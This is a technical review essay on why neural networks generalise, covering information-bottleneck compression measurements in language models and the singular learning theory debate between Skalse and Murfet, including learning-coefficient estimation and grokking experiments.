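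Other models varied:

| Model | Later pre-training |
|---|---|
| OLMo2 32B | compresses and approaches the limit |
| OLMo2 7B | compresses and approaches the limit |
| OLMo2 1B | oscillates and drifts slowly away from the limit |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | compresses somewhat but doesn't approach the limit |
| Pythia 1.4B | compresses |
| Pythia 6.9B | still expanding |

Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough parameters for the complexity of its data, which would explain the result for OLMo2 1B. They consider Pythia 6.9B undertrained, because the Pythia models saw only about 7.5% as much text as OLMo2 1B. Both explanations are plausible, but together they could be used to explain away almost any model's failure to compress, unless someone says beforehand how large a model and how much text are enough.

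Conklin's thesis had already found mixed results. The overall entropy of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, showed no trend towards compression. Pythia 410M's overall entropy fell briefly near the start of training, rose, and then fell again. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) applied different geometric measures to OLMo2 checkpoints and found three phases. The number of phases seems to depend partly on the measure and on how early the checkpoints begin.

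### How close to optimal?

The "limit" in these results is the straight line $I(Y;Z)=I(X;Z)$, which follows because a summary of $X$ cannot hold more information about $Y$ than it holds about $X$. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the true information bottleneck frontier is generally lower. They tried to compute the frontier, but the calculation stopped converging for vocabularies above about 50,000 tokens.

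The earlier wet-grass example shows how large the difference can be. Let $X$ be whether it rained and $Y$ whether the grass is wet. A perfect record of the rain holds one bit about $X$ but only 0.28 bits about $Y$, so its optimality is 0.28. Rain only partly determines whether the grass is wet, so no compressed version of $X$ can score above 0.36, and even an ideal compression would be far below the line.

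A loose limit would not by itself undermine the result, since a model close to a loose limit must be even closer to the strict one. But it is unclear how models get so close to a ratio of 1 when text is only partly predictable. At least two possible reasons have nothing to do with good compression. One is that $X$ leaves out earlier context. A hidden state can contain clues about the next token from a hundred tokens earlier, and these count towards $I(Y;Z)$ but not necessarily towards $I(X;Z)$ when $X$ is a few tokens long, so the line is no longer a strict limit.

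Rare labels also push the ratio towards 1. If every preceding phrase and every following phrase occurs only once in the sample, each label has a single hidden state, so the estimates of $I(X;Z)$ and $I(Y;Z)$ are equal even in an untrained network. Some of the four-token estimates cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data and the models' closeness to the line. They consider the estimates for up to three tokens reliable.

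Neither effect easily explains why the ratio changes during training on a fixed sample, but both make its level hard to interpret. Running the same analysis on a network with random weights would help. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) used this kind of control on nine image classifiers in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. They measured how well a decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output, and found that the difference between trained and random weights varied across designs.

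The short labels also make a fall in complexity hard to interpret. In the example of "bank" and "tree", suppose the model learns to use context, so that "bank" now points north when it concerns money and east when it concerns rivers, while "tree" points east for plants and south for family trees. If all four meanings are equally common, information about the token falls from 1 bit to 0.5, but information about the full input, including the context, rises from 1 bit to 1.5. The model has learned to tell meanings apart, though the one-token measurement makes it look as if it has forgotten something. Something like this may be happening in real models, since Conklin and colleagues find that in better models a smaller share of the information is about the token itself and a larger share is about its local context.

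### What late layers keep

When $X$ is the full context, the true mutual information doesn't fall. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for standard transformers, the design behind most language models. With probability one over the random starting parameters, any two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. This holds because the parameter settings at which two prompts produce the same hidden state form a set of zero volume, and gradient descent doesn't move the parameters into it.

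The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the team also checked about 5 billion pairs of prompts for collisions in each of several models and found none. They then tried to recover 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small by testing candidate tokens one position at a time. The method recovered every prompt exactly, though it needs the hidden states at every position.

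This is the language-model equivalent of the flat line at 12 bits in the 2017 network, so the strongest objection from 2018, that a deterministic network doesn't lose the information it appears to lose, still applies.

The theorem doesn't show that a model's later layers can use all this detail. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested what simple classifiers could recover from a model's hidden states. They asked three vision-language models for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained the classifiers, called linear probes, to read other facts about the image from the hidden states.

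Probes on Qwen3-VL-8B could recover attributes that the question hadn't mentioned. On the best layer, they identified the object's size 89% of the time and its material 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They estimated the number of other objects with an average error of 0.6, compared with 2.0 for the baseline. The last layer usually did about as well as the best one. Some of this detail also reached the logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. The two scores for "yes" and "no" contained almost no information about size or material, but the top 70 or so scores gave accuracies of 81% for size and 71% for material.

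These findings are consistent with the fall in soft entropy. Conklin and colleagues measure how widely hidden states spread over 100 random directions, while a probe is trained to find the one direction that best reveals a particular fact. In a hidden state of several thousand numbers, the size of a sphere could reliably shift the state along one direction while barely changing the averaged shares. A model can therefore arrange its states more and more around what predicts the next token and still keep plenty of other detail. Conklin and colleagues also studied text models during training, whereas the probes were applied to finished models that read images.

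They also differ in what counts as irrelevant. The sphere's size doesn't matter to the question about a blue sphere, but it may matter to the user's next question. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model must support tasks that nobody knows in advance, so it is unclear what $Y$ should be. If almost any detail might be useful later, the theory gives little reason to expect a model to discard it.

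### Does compression improve performance?

Conklin and colleagues compared 47 open models from six families on six benchmarks. Preference information had the highest correlation with average performance, at 0.76. They measured it by taking pairs of answers to the same prompt and calculating how much a model's hidden states revealed about which answer raters had preferred. Because raters often preferred the more correct or relevant answer, this largely measures whether a model can tell good answers from bad ones. Models that can do so unsurprisingly do better on benchmarks. The result also concerns information that a model keeps rather than discards.

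The evidence about compression is weaker. Performance had a correlation of 0.52 with optimality, 0.38 with lower complexity, and almost zero with expressivity alone. For following precise instructions, the correlation with optimality was only 0.07.

Models in the same family share data and training methods, so 47 models provide much less evidence than 47 independent experiments. The team also calculated correlations adjusted for the number of parameters, but the models differ in the quantity and quality of their training data as well. Conklin's thesis has a cleaner comparison of 25 BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. Overall entropy did not correlate significantly with later performance on either of two language tasks. On one of them, models with a larger share of information about context tended to perform better (a correlation of 0.41).

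ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, included *Learning is Forgetting* in its 2026 programme, but no published reply or independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The results from language models do not fully resolve the older criticisms of the information bottleneck. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) lists these as the difficulty of estimating mutual information, the absence of compression in some networks, and the doubtful causal link between compression and generalisation. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova et al., 2026) also reports that the correlation between geometric clustering and information compression changes sign under some training settings, which suggests that an unknown factor affects both.

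Conklin's post also supports the causal claim with the fact that a model trained on terabytes of text has only gigabytes of weights, so it cannot store everything. This kind of compression concerns how much the weights retain about the training set, whereas soft entropy measures how hidden states vary with the input. Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound has separate terms for these two quantities, and evidence of compression in one doesn't establish it in the other.

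Language models often see each piece of training text only once, so their loss on a new batch is close to their loss on unseen data. The original information bottleneck theory was meant to explain why networks don't overfit, but there is little overfitting in a single pass. The interesting question is whether compression helps models generalise to new kinds of task.

To find out, researchers would have to change compression while keeping everything else as similar as possible. They could take one model at the point where its loss begins to flatten and continue training several copies on the same text for the same number of steps. Some copies would get an extra penalty on complexity, some a penalty that stops complexity from falling, and some a penalty of similar strength on an unrelated quantity. The last group is a control, since any extra penalty might act as a regulariser. Soft entropy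 is a suitable measure of complexity because gradient descent can optimise it directly, though the researchers should confirm the compression with a different measure. They would then compare the copies on new tasks at equal training loss, and repeat the experiment with several random seeds.

If compression causes generalisation, the copies pushed to compress should do better and those prevented from compressing should do worse, even with the same amount of training. If compression and generalisation both result from longer training, performance should depend on the amount of training and hardly at all on the penalty. Goldfeld and colleagues ran a small version of this test by constraining the weights of a noisy tanh network, which removed most of the compression without harming performance.

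The closest experiment at a larger scale is *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization*, which alternated between memorising and compressing while training GPT-2. This halved a measure of the entropy of the model's representations and improved its prediction loss by 4.8%. The result supports a causal role for compression, but the method also changed the training schedule, which might have helped by itself. Other recent results are less favourable to compression. *Compression Through Time* (2026) found that prolonged compression can harm generalisation in small recurrent networks that are short of capacity. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), which compared networks across random seeds and regularisation strengths, found that the relation between compression and accuracy depended on the architecture and the dataset.

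## Singular learning theory: the theorems and the dispute over generalisation

Singular learning theory concerns a network's parameters, whereas the information bottleneck concerns the activity inside its layers. It deals in particular with how many parameter settings do a job almost equally well. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory over some twenty years as a theory of Bayesian statistics. Its theorems describe how the Bayesian free energy and the expected prediction error change as data accumulate, for a much wider class of models than the textbook theory covers. Both sides of the dispute accept the theorems but disagree about how far the theorems explain why neural networks generalise.

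### Why networks are singular

Textbook statistics assumes that any change in the parameters changes the function. Under that assumption, the loss is shaped like a bowl near the best parameters, and the posterior narrows to a bell curve around the bottom as the amount of data grows.

Even one neuron can violate this assumption. Suppose a neuron outputs $a\tanh(bx)$ and the correct output is always zero. The neuron is correct whenever $a=0$ or $b=0$, so the best settings form two lines that cross at the origin. For small weights, $\tanh(bx)$ is close to $bx$, so the loss near the crossing is approximately proportional to $a^2b^2$, which is not bowl-shaped.

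Larger networks have many such freedoms. Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged, whatever the function is. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, calls freedoms of this kind boring. The interesting ones exist only for some functions. For example, if a network can solve a task without one of its neurons, that neuron's output weight can be zero, and its input weights are then free to vary. A model is called singular if, at some parameter values, the parameters can change without changing the function, at least to a first approximation.

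### The expansion of the free energy

The Bayesian free energy $F_n$ scores a whole model class on $n$ observations, and a lower score is better. For a regular model with $d$ parameters, the classical approximation is

$$F_n\approx nL+\frac d2\log n$$

where $L$ is the average log loss at the best setting. The data determine each parameter to a precision of about $1/\sqrt n$, so only about that fraction of its original range remains plausible. Taking minus the logarithm gives a cost of $\tfrac12\log n$ for each parameter.

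Watanabe's expansion replaces the parameter count with two numbers that describe the shape of the loss near its minimum:

$$F_n\approx nL+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$$

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerated excess loss $t$ shrinks. The multiplicity $m$ is a correction to that rate:

$$V(t)\approx c\,t^{\lambda}\,(-\log t)^{m-1}$$

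With $n$ observations, settings whose excess loss is below about $1/n$ are hard to tell apart. Substituting $t=1/n$ and taking minus the logarithm gives the two penalty terms. If the loss near its minimum is a sum of $k$ independent squares, then $\lambda=k/2$. A regular model has $k=d$, so $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$, as in the classical formula.

The following table compares three losses with two parameters, each between −1 and 1. The penalties leave out constant terms.

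| Loss | Share of settings with loss below 0.01 | Share below 0.0001 | λ | m | Penalty at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ (bowl) | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 1 | 1 | 9.2 nats |
| $w_1^2$ (valley) | 10% | 1% | 1/2 | 1 | 4.6 nats |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ (crossing) | 33% | 5.6% | 1/2 | 2 | 2.4 nats |

For the crossing, $\tfrac12\log 10{,}000$ is 4.61 and $\log\log 10{,}000$ is 2.22, which leaves 2.39. The constants matter little here. If all settings are equally likely beforehand and we ignore sampling noise, the full integrals give 9.5 nats for the bowl and 3.0 for the crossing. Averaged over its parameters, the crossing therefore gives the data about 630 times as much probability as the bowl does, although both models have two parameters and fit perfectly at their best settings.

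More complicated losses need a change of coordinates. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives the formal definition. A theorem from algebraic geometry guarantees coordinates $u_i$ in which the excess loss is a product of powers $u_i^{k_i}$, up to a factor that doesn't affect the result. The change of coordinates scales volume by a product of powers $u_i^{h_i}$. Then $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $(h_i+1)/k_i$, and $m$ counts how many coordinates attain it at the same point. The crossing is already a product, with $k_1=k_2=2$ and $h_1=h_2=0$, so both coordinates give 1/2. For the bowl, setting $w_1=u_1$ and $w_2=u_1u_2$ turns the loss into $u_1^2(1+u_2^2)$ and scales volume by $u_1$, which gives $(1+1)/2=1$.

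Kurumadani also proves upper bounds on $\lambda$ for networks with one hidden layer, and describes the rule as a shopping problem in which $2\lambda$ is at most the number of items a budget can buy. One example is a network with one input, one output and 100 tanh neurons without biases, where the correct output is zero. The budget is the number of spare input weights, which is 100. The series for tanh contains only odd powers, so the shop has one item at each odd price, starting at 1. The ten cheapest items cost 100 in total, so $2\lambda$ is at most 10 and $\lambda$ is at most 5. For networks with a single input, the rule agrees with the exact values already known.

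This network has 200 weights, so the classical penalty at $n=10{,}000$ would be 921 nats. In a Bayesian analysis, the penalty is $5\log n$, or 46 nats, about the same as for a regular model with ten parameters.

### Jumps and prediction errors

The same expansion applies to separate regions of parameter space, each with its own local $\lambda$ and $L$. Suppose one region contains a simple solution with $\lambda=4$ and another contains a more accurate solution with $\lambda=5$, whose loss is lower by 0.01 nats per observation. The accurate solution's better fit lowers the $nL$ term by $0.01n$ nats, while its larger $\lambda$ raises the $\lambda\log n$ term by $\log n$. The reduction starts to exceed the increase at about 647 observations.

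| Observations | Solution the posterior favours | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | simple | 15 to 1 |
| 1,000 | accurate | 22 to 1 |
| 2,000 | accurate | about 240,000 to 1 |

The posterior can therefore move suddenly from one kind of solution to another, which doesn't happen in the textbook picture of a single narrowing bell curve. Murfet told Filan that this is the main thing to know about the theory. But the calculation leaves out constant terms, including the prior probability of each region, and Murfet acknowledges that these were not negligible in the small networks that Murfet's group studied. A difference of 3 nats in these terms between the regions would move the switch above to about 250 or about 990 observations, depending on the sign of the difference. The jumps happen as the amount of data grows, whereas training loss curves follow one network through successive steps of gradient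 descent.

The link to generalisation is that the average rise in free energy from one more observation equals the expected loss in predicting it. Since $\log(n+1)-\log n$ is about $1/n$, the excess prediction error is about

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}$$

For the 200-weight network at $n=10{,}000$, that is at most 0.0005 nats, compared with 0.01 for a regular model of the same size. The result applies to a Bayesian prediction, which averages the outputs of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. Nobody can compute this average for a large network, and practitioners instead use the one setting that training reached.

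### Skalse's polynomial

In 2023, introductions to the theory often relied on a chain of reasoning. The posterior favours low $\lambda$, low $\lambda$ means few effective parameters, few effective parameters mean a simple function, and simple functions generalise. Jesse Hoogland, who applies the theory to AI safety, had written the last three links as a row of phrases joined by equivalence signs. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse accepts that low $\lambda$ eventually wins under the theory's assumptions, but denies that the mathematics connects it to simple functions. Skalse's counterexample is a learner with 15 parameters:

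$$f(x)=\theta_1x^4+\theta_2\theta_3x^3+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}$$

The training set is the single point (1, 1). Both $f(x)=1$ and $f(x)=x^4$ fit it, and the constant function is intuitively the better guess. Skalse argues that $x^4$ has the lower $\lambda$, because more parameters can vary around it without changing the function.

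This is wrong about $\lambda$. Fixing any function fixes five coefficients and leaves ten dimensions free. With enough varied data to identify the function, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to $\lambda$, whether its target is zero or not, so $\lambda$ is 5/2 for all five single-term functions and only the multiplicity $m$ differs. A product of $k$ parameters with a target of zero has a crossing where all $k$ are zero, which adds $k-1$ to $m$. This gives $m=11$ when the true function is $x^4$ and $m=7$ when it is the constant. The free energy formula does favour $x^4$, by $4\log\log n$, or 8.9 nats at $n=10{,}000$, but with multiplicities this high the omitted constants could also be large.

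With only the point (1, 1), even that difference disappears. The loss depends only on the error at $x=1$, and changing $\theta_1$ always changes $f(1)$, so every perfect fit has $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$. Skalse is still probably right about what the learner would do. If the parameters are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the coefficient of $x^4$ has an average size of 1/2, while the constant term, a product of five parameters, has an average size of 1/32, so the learner will rarely fit the point with the constant term. But this preference comes from how much of the prior each function occupies, not from the learning coefficient.

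A smaller example makes Skalse's point without this problem:

$$f(x)=a^3+bx$$

Suppose the data identify the function. If the truth is the constant 1, then $a=1$ and $b=0$. Near $a=1$, the change in the cube is proportional to the change in $a$, so the loss is quadratic in both parameters and $\lambda=1$. If the truth is $x$, then $a=0$ and $b=1$. An error in $a$ now contributes $a^6$ to the loss, so the volume of values of $a$ with loss below $t$ shrinks only as $t^{1/6}$. Adding the usual $\tfrac12$ for $b$ gives $\lambda=\tfrac16+\tfrac12=\tfrac23$. The constant has the higher learning coefficient, although most people would call it simpler than the line, and this learner's excess prediction error is about 50% higher when the truth is constant.

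The example $a^3+bx$ also avoids an objection that a defender of the theory raised in the comments on Skalse's post. The 15-parameter polynomial has the same symmetries everywhere, whereas the defender thought that the important freedoms in a neural network are local. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide without changing the function, but only until it reaches the next joint. Simpler functions have more of these freedoms. The function $a^3+bx$ has no symmetries, and its degeneracy at $a=0$ is purely local, but it still favours the line over the constant.

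Skalse accepts that low $\lambda$ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks, and Kurumadani's rule is consistent with this. If the true function needs one tanh neuron, the upper limit on $\lambda$ for the 100-neuron network rises from 5 to 5.97, and if it needs two, to 6.95. These are only upper limits, but they rise because each neuron the function needs leaves one fewer that can vary freely. However, this connection comes from the design of the network, and the general theorem also holds for designs where low $\lambda$ goes with complexity.

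### Murfet's two questions

Murfet's reply, in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, separates two puzzles that people call "generalisation":

- **(i)** How can a model with far too many parameters generalise at all, when the classical penalty seems to rule it out?
- **(ii)** Why do neural networks, out of all the models with too many parameters, in fact generalise well?

Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering (i). In the 200-weight network, for example, the penalty depends on $\lambda$ and not on the number of weights. But the formulas hold in the limit of large $n$, concern Bayesian predictions instead of ordinary test error, and rely on technical conditions that might fail in practice.

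Murfet agrees with Skalse that the theory doesn't answer (ii). An answer would have to use something specific to neural networks, and the exact results at the time covered only simple designs, such as shallow tanh networks and linear networks. The answer would also have to explain what makes a dataset "natural". Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism, and later added a note to the post recommending Murfet's comment.

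What they still disagree about is how much the theory contributes to answering (ii). A closer relative of test error takes the expected loss of one setting drawn from the posterior, and Watanabe's theorems give it as

$$G(n)\approx L_0+\frac{\lambda+\nu}{n}$$

where $L_0$ is roughly the lowest loss the model can reach, and $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the fit varies across the posterior. Question (ii) then becomes why neural networks have low $L_0$, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ on natural data. Murfet considers this real progress. Skalse accepts that the reduction is not trivial, but expects to learn more by studying which functions the parameters produce.

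Skalse had also written that the theory abstracts away from both the prior and the map from parameters to functions. Foré, in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, finds this puzzling, because $\lambda$ depends on the data distribution, the prior and the map, and the polynomial example works only because the map affects the result. Foré is right, and Skalse's wording was too strong. But the theorem takes the map as given, and researchers can use it to work out what follows from a value of $\lambda$, but not to explain why the value should be low. Foré suggests the real complaint is that the theory does not currently provide what deep learning researchers are interested in.

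Murfet also conceded that some introductory writing had misled people and that Skalse's criticism of the messaging was fair. At a meeting in Berkeley and elsewhere, Murfet had met people who believed that the theory had somehow resolved (ii). Liam Carroll, who had written a widely read introduction called *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, defended the title. Hardly anyone knew about the theory at the time, so Carroll thought it reasonable to attract attention first and explain the details later. The confusion seems to have persisted. The published summary of Hoogland's 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, begins with the claim that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize".

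### How much data is enough?

Skalse's other main objection is that the theory relies on the limit of infinite data. With unlimited data, any well-behaved learner eventually rules out the functions that generalise badly, and classical theory already explains this. The puzzle is why networks do well with little data. Watanabe's expansion applies to a fixed network as the number of examples grows, whereas the network that memorised random labels had far more parameters than training photographs.

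Skalse also doubts that the most singular points dominate the posterior, and gives the loss $\min(|x|,|y|)$ as an example. This loss is lowest along two crossing lines, but a random walk on its surface would spend little of its time near the crossing. The theorems don't apply here because they require the loss to be analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and this surface has sharp creases. Networks with ReLU neurons also have creases.

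Smoothness helps less than one might expect. In the earlier example $w_1^2w_2^2$, the posterior concentrates at the crossing as $n$ grows, but extremely slowly, because the crossing has the same $\lambda$ as the lines and differs only in $m$. The central square in which both weights are smaller than 0.1 makes up 1% of the total area. With 10,000 observations, it holds about 18% of the posterior. It would take about 14 million observations to reach half, and about $10^{39}$ to reach 90%. The posterior concentrates much faster where $\lambda$ itself differs between points.

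Murfet regards the usefulness of the limit as an empirical question, and reported that the free energy formula worked surprisingly well for small $n$ in a toy network. Researchers have since estimated local learning coefficients in larger networks. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob raises another problem, which is that an arbitrarily small error in modelling the loss can remove an exact singularity.

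### The simplicity-bias account

Skalse offers a rival answer to question (ii), which has two parts. The first is that the map from parameters to functions is heavily biased towards simple functions. If someone picks the parameters at random, the probability of getting a function $f$ is very roughly

$$P(f)\approx 2^{-K(f)}$$

where $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The second is that training by stochastic gradient descent resembles picking at random among the parameter settings that fit the data. If both are true, training will usually find a simple function that fits.

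A single neuron shows a bias of this kind. Let it have two inputs, each 0 or 1, and let it put out 1 if $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs, so without any bias each would have a probability of 6.25%. Drawing the three parameters uniformly between −1 and 1 gives a very different result:

| Function | Probability |
|---|---|
| always 0 | 27% |
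| always 1 | 27% |
| copy the first input | 4.2% |
| 1 only if both inputs are 1 | 2.1% |
| 1 only if the inputs differ | 0% |

As evidence for the first part, Skalse cites earlier results in which many network designs were exponentially biased towards low complexity, under several measures of complexity. Another argument is that changing a network's design often greatly changes how it generalises, while changing the optimiser usually has a comparatively small effect. This is what one would expect if generalisation depended mostly on the map, which the design determines. Skalse also points out that a large random network usually contains a smaller one that performs reasonably well, which training can uncover just by setting some weights to zero.

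Skalse's account also assumes that real problems tend to have simple solutions, which Skalse acknowledges mathematics can't establish. Sterkenburg and colleagues criticised this assumption in explanations based on simplicity, and singular learning theory needs a similar one. One commenter argued that wide networks have a lower $\lambda$ when a narrower network generated the data, much as in Kurumadani's limits. Skalse answered that assuming small networks describe the world well is equivalent to assuming that networks have the right bias.

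A later comment on the post makes a more specific objection, that the bias towards simplicity doesn't single out neural networks. To describe a function, one can describe the map and then say which part of parameter space produces the function. If that part is a fraction $P(f)$ of the whole, locating it takes about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. The shortest description can't be longer than this one, so

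$$P(f)\le 2^{-K(f)+c}$$

where $c$ is small if the map itself is simple. No simple map can therefore give much probability to any one complex function, and this includes the maps used in polynomial fitting, which often generalises badly. But the inequality is only an upper limit, and simple functions may fall far below it. The single neuron never computes "1 only if the inputs differ", although that function has a very short description. According to the comment, what needs explaining is why neural networks have fewer of these blind spots than other learners do. Louis (2025), in lecture slides that compare neural networks with polynomial fits, still calls the networks' choice of solutions that work the "central theoretical conundrum".

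The simplicity-bias account and singular learning theory are closer than the dispute suggests, because both measure how much of parameter space leads to a given result. *My impression of singular learning theory* tries to do without the geometry by treating parameters as the finite set of numbers a computer can store and counting how many settings produce each function. It argues that if continuous parameters were essential for generalisation, networks should have become worse when engineers switched to less precise numbers, but they didn't.

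A commenter replied that the geometry also differs between settings that produce the same function. In the model $f(x)=\theta_1\theta_2x$, the settings (0, 0) and (0, 1) both give zero everywhere. If training stops at (0.1, 1), slightly short of (0, 1), the function is $0.1x$, but if it stops at (0.1, 0.1), a similar distance from (0, 0), the function is only $0.01x$. The post's author accepted that counting settings at a fixed precision can hide how this behaviour changes with scale, but could not think of any new prediction about neural networks that followed from it.

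The second part of Skalse's account, that gradient descent resembles random sampling, matters for both theories, because singular learning theory also applies to ordinary training only through the posterior. Skalse considers the resemblance close. Murfet suspects that the gap is larger, and told Filan that the relation is unlikely to be worked out soon. Another commenter on Skalse's post pointed out that networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face) sometimes memorise the examples instead of learning the rule, and thought that only a real difference between the two processes could explain this. Skalse replied that memorising solutions also have some probability under the posterior, so random sampling would sometimes find them too. A direct test would be to train many such networks and compare how often they memorise with the probability of memorising under the posterior.

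## Singular learning theory: measurements on trained networks

Researchers can estimate the learning coefficient λ near the trained parameters by perturbing them slightly and measuring how much the loss rises. Most experiments in singular learning theory use this local learning coefficient or a close variant. Even the theory's sharpest critic on this point thinks the measurements are useful, and the dispute is over whether singularities explain them.

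### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Let $w^*$ be the trained parameters and $n$ the number of examples. The standard estimator, which Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced in 2023, is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\big)$$

The average is over random settings $w$, drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big)$$

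A larger $n\beta$ favours settings with a low loss, and a larger $\gamma$ ties the draws more tightly to $w^*$.

Suppose the loss rises as $\tfrac12\mu w^2$ in one direction. If $\gamma$ is negligible, the draws have variance $1/(n\beta\mu)$, so the loss rises by $1/(2n\beta)$ on average, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. The curvature $\mu$ cancels because the draws spread less in a steeper direction, but the loss rises more for a given displacement. A direction in which the loss rises as $w^4$ contributes 1/4, and a flat direction contributes nothing.

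When $\gamma$ matters, a quadratic direction contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}$$

With 10,000 examples and the usual $\beta=1/\log n$, $n\beta$ is about 1,086. If $\gamma=1$, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.50, one with curvature 0.001 contributes 0.26, and one with curvature 0.00001 contributes 0.005. A parameter that the data determine only weakly can therefore look almost unconstrained.

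Researchers usually draw the settings with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with random noise added at each step. They have to choose the step size, $\beta$, $\gamma$, the number of steps and how many early steps to discard. Steps that are too small keep the draws close to $w^*$ and make the estimate too low, while steps that are too large can make the sampler diverge. For example, with the loss $w^4$, steps of 0.01 times the gradient and no noise, the sampler moves from $w=5$ to 0, but from $w=10$ it moves to −30 and then to 1,050.

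Watanabe proved that the estimate is right on average for large $n$ if $\beta$ shrinks as $1/\log n$ and the draws stay in a bounded region. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) acknowledge in *From Global to Local* that their experiments don't keep the draws in such a region, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Nor do the existing proofs that SGLD samples correctly, because they assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow. The best way to check the estimates is therefore to compare them with known answers.

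### Networks with known answers

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. A single matrix could compute the same function, but many combinations of matrices give the same product. Mathematicians have worked out exact learning coefficients for these networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks with between about 100,000 and 100 million parameters, which they set directly to perfect solutions.

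Every sampler's estimates were correct on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs failed at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD, a version that scales the steps separately for each parameter, was accurate over a wider range. It also fails obviously when the steps are too large, while plain SGLD can return plausible but wrong numbers. Even with well-chosen steps, plain SGLD's estimates were too low at the most degenerate solutions, and RMSPropSGLD's were too high at less degenerate ones. The team could test those less degenerate solutions only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

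ReLU networks have no exact values to check against, so *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compared SGLD with a slower, standard sampler on a small ReLU network. The two agreed on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports experiments on two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a middle layer of $r$ neurons. The exact learning coefficient is $\lambda=100r-0.5r^2$, and the curve fitted to the estimates was $87.3r-0.43r^2$. Both fitted coefficients were about 13 or 14% too small, but the curve had the right shape, which is enough for many uses.

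Lakkapragada also fitted polynomials, which are regular models, so λ should be half the number of coefficients. The estimates were lower, and fell further when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Lakkapragada argues that a narrow interval creates singularities because different polynomials can agree on it, but polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical. Weak curvature is a likelier explanation. When inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of $x^{20}$ by 1 raises the mean squared error by only about $2\times10^{-14}$, so the sampler can vary that coefficient almost freely. With only 500 data points, a polynomial of degree 1,000 also has hundreds of directions in coefficient space that the data don't constrain at all. A low estimate is therefore not evidence of a singularity in Watanabe's sense.

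### Stages of training and grokking

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked the local learning coefficient during the training of small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. One was a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each (these move information between positions in the text), trained for 50,000 steps. Changes in the curve of $\hat\lambda$ coincided with the appearance of new language abilities. The team also used the curves to work out when certain circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out one task, began to form.

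Researchers found this by measurement, since the theorems don't specify which abilities a language model will acquire or when. Researchers also can't identify the ability from the curve, so they have to establish it separately. Many properties of a network change together during training, so the fact that two changes happen at the same time is fairly weak evidence that they are connected.

Grokking offers a stricter test. A network that groks first memorises its training examples and then, long after its training accuracy reaches 100%, starts to answer new questions correctly. If training behaves like Bayesian learning, it should move towards solutions with lower λ among those that fit equally well. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained networks to add numbers modulo 53, with 1,024 hidden neurons that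 square their inputs. Averaged over 100 random seeds, $\hat\lambda$, which the team estimated from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new questions improved. The theory suggests this fall, but it wasn't a novel prediction, since Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob had reported similar curves in 2023.

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ. For addition modulo $p$ with $K$ hidden neurons, the generalising solution should have

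$$\lambda=\tfrac12K(3p-1)$$

They confirmed that the final estimate grows linearly with both $p$ and $K$. However, the network has $3pK$ weights, and the formula simply subtracts one weight per neuron for a scaling freedom and halves the result. With $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$ it gives 80,896, only 0.6% below the 81,408 for a regular model with $3pK$ weights. Counting weights and ignoring singularities would therefore predict almost the same lines. The growth with $p$ had also been known since 2023.

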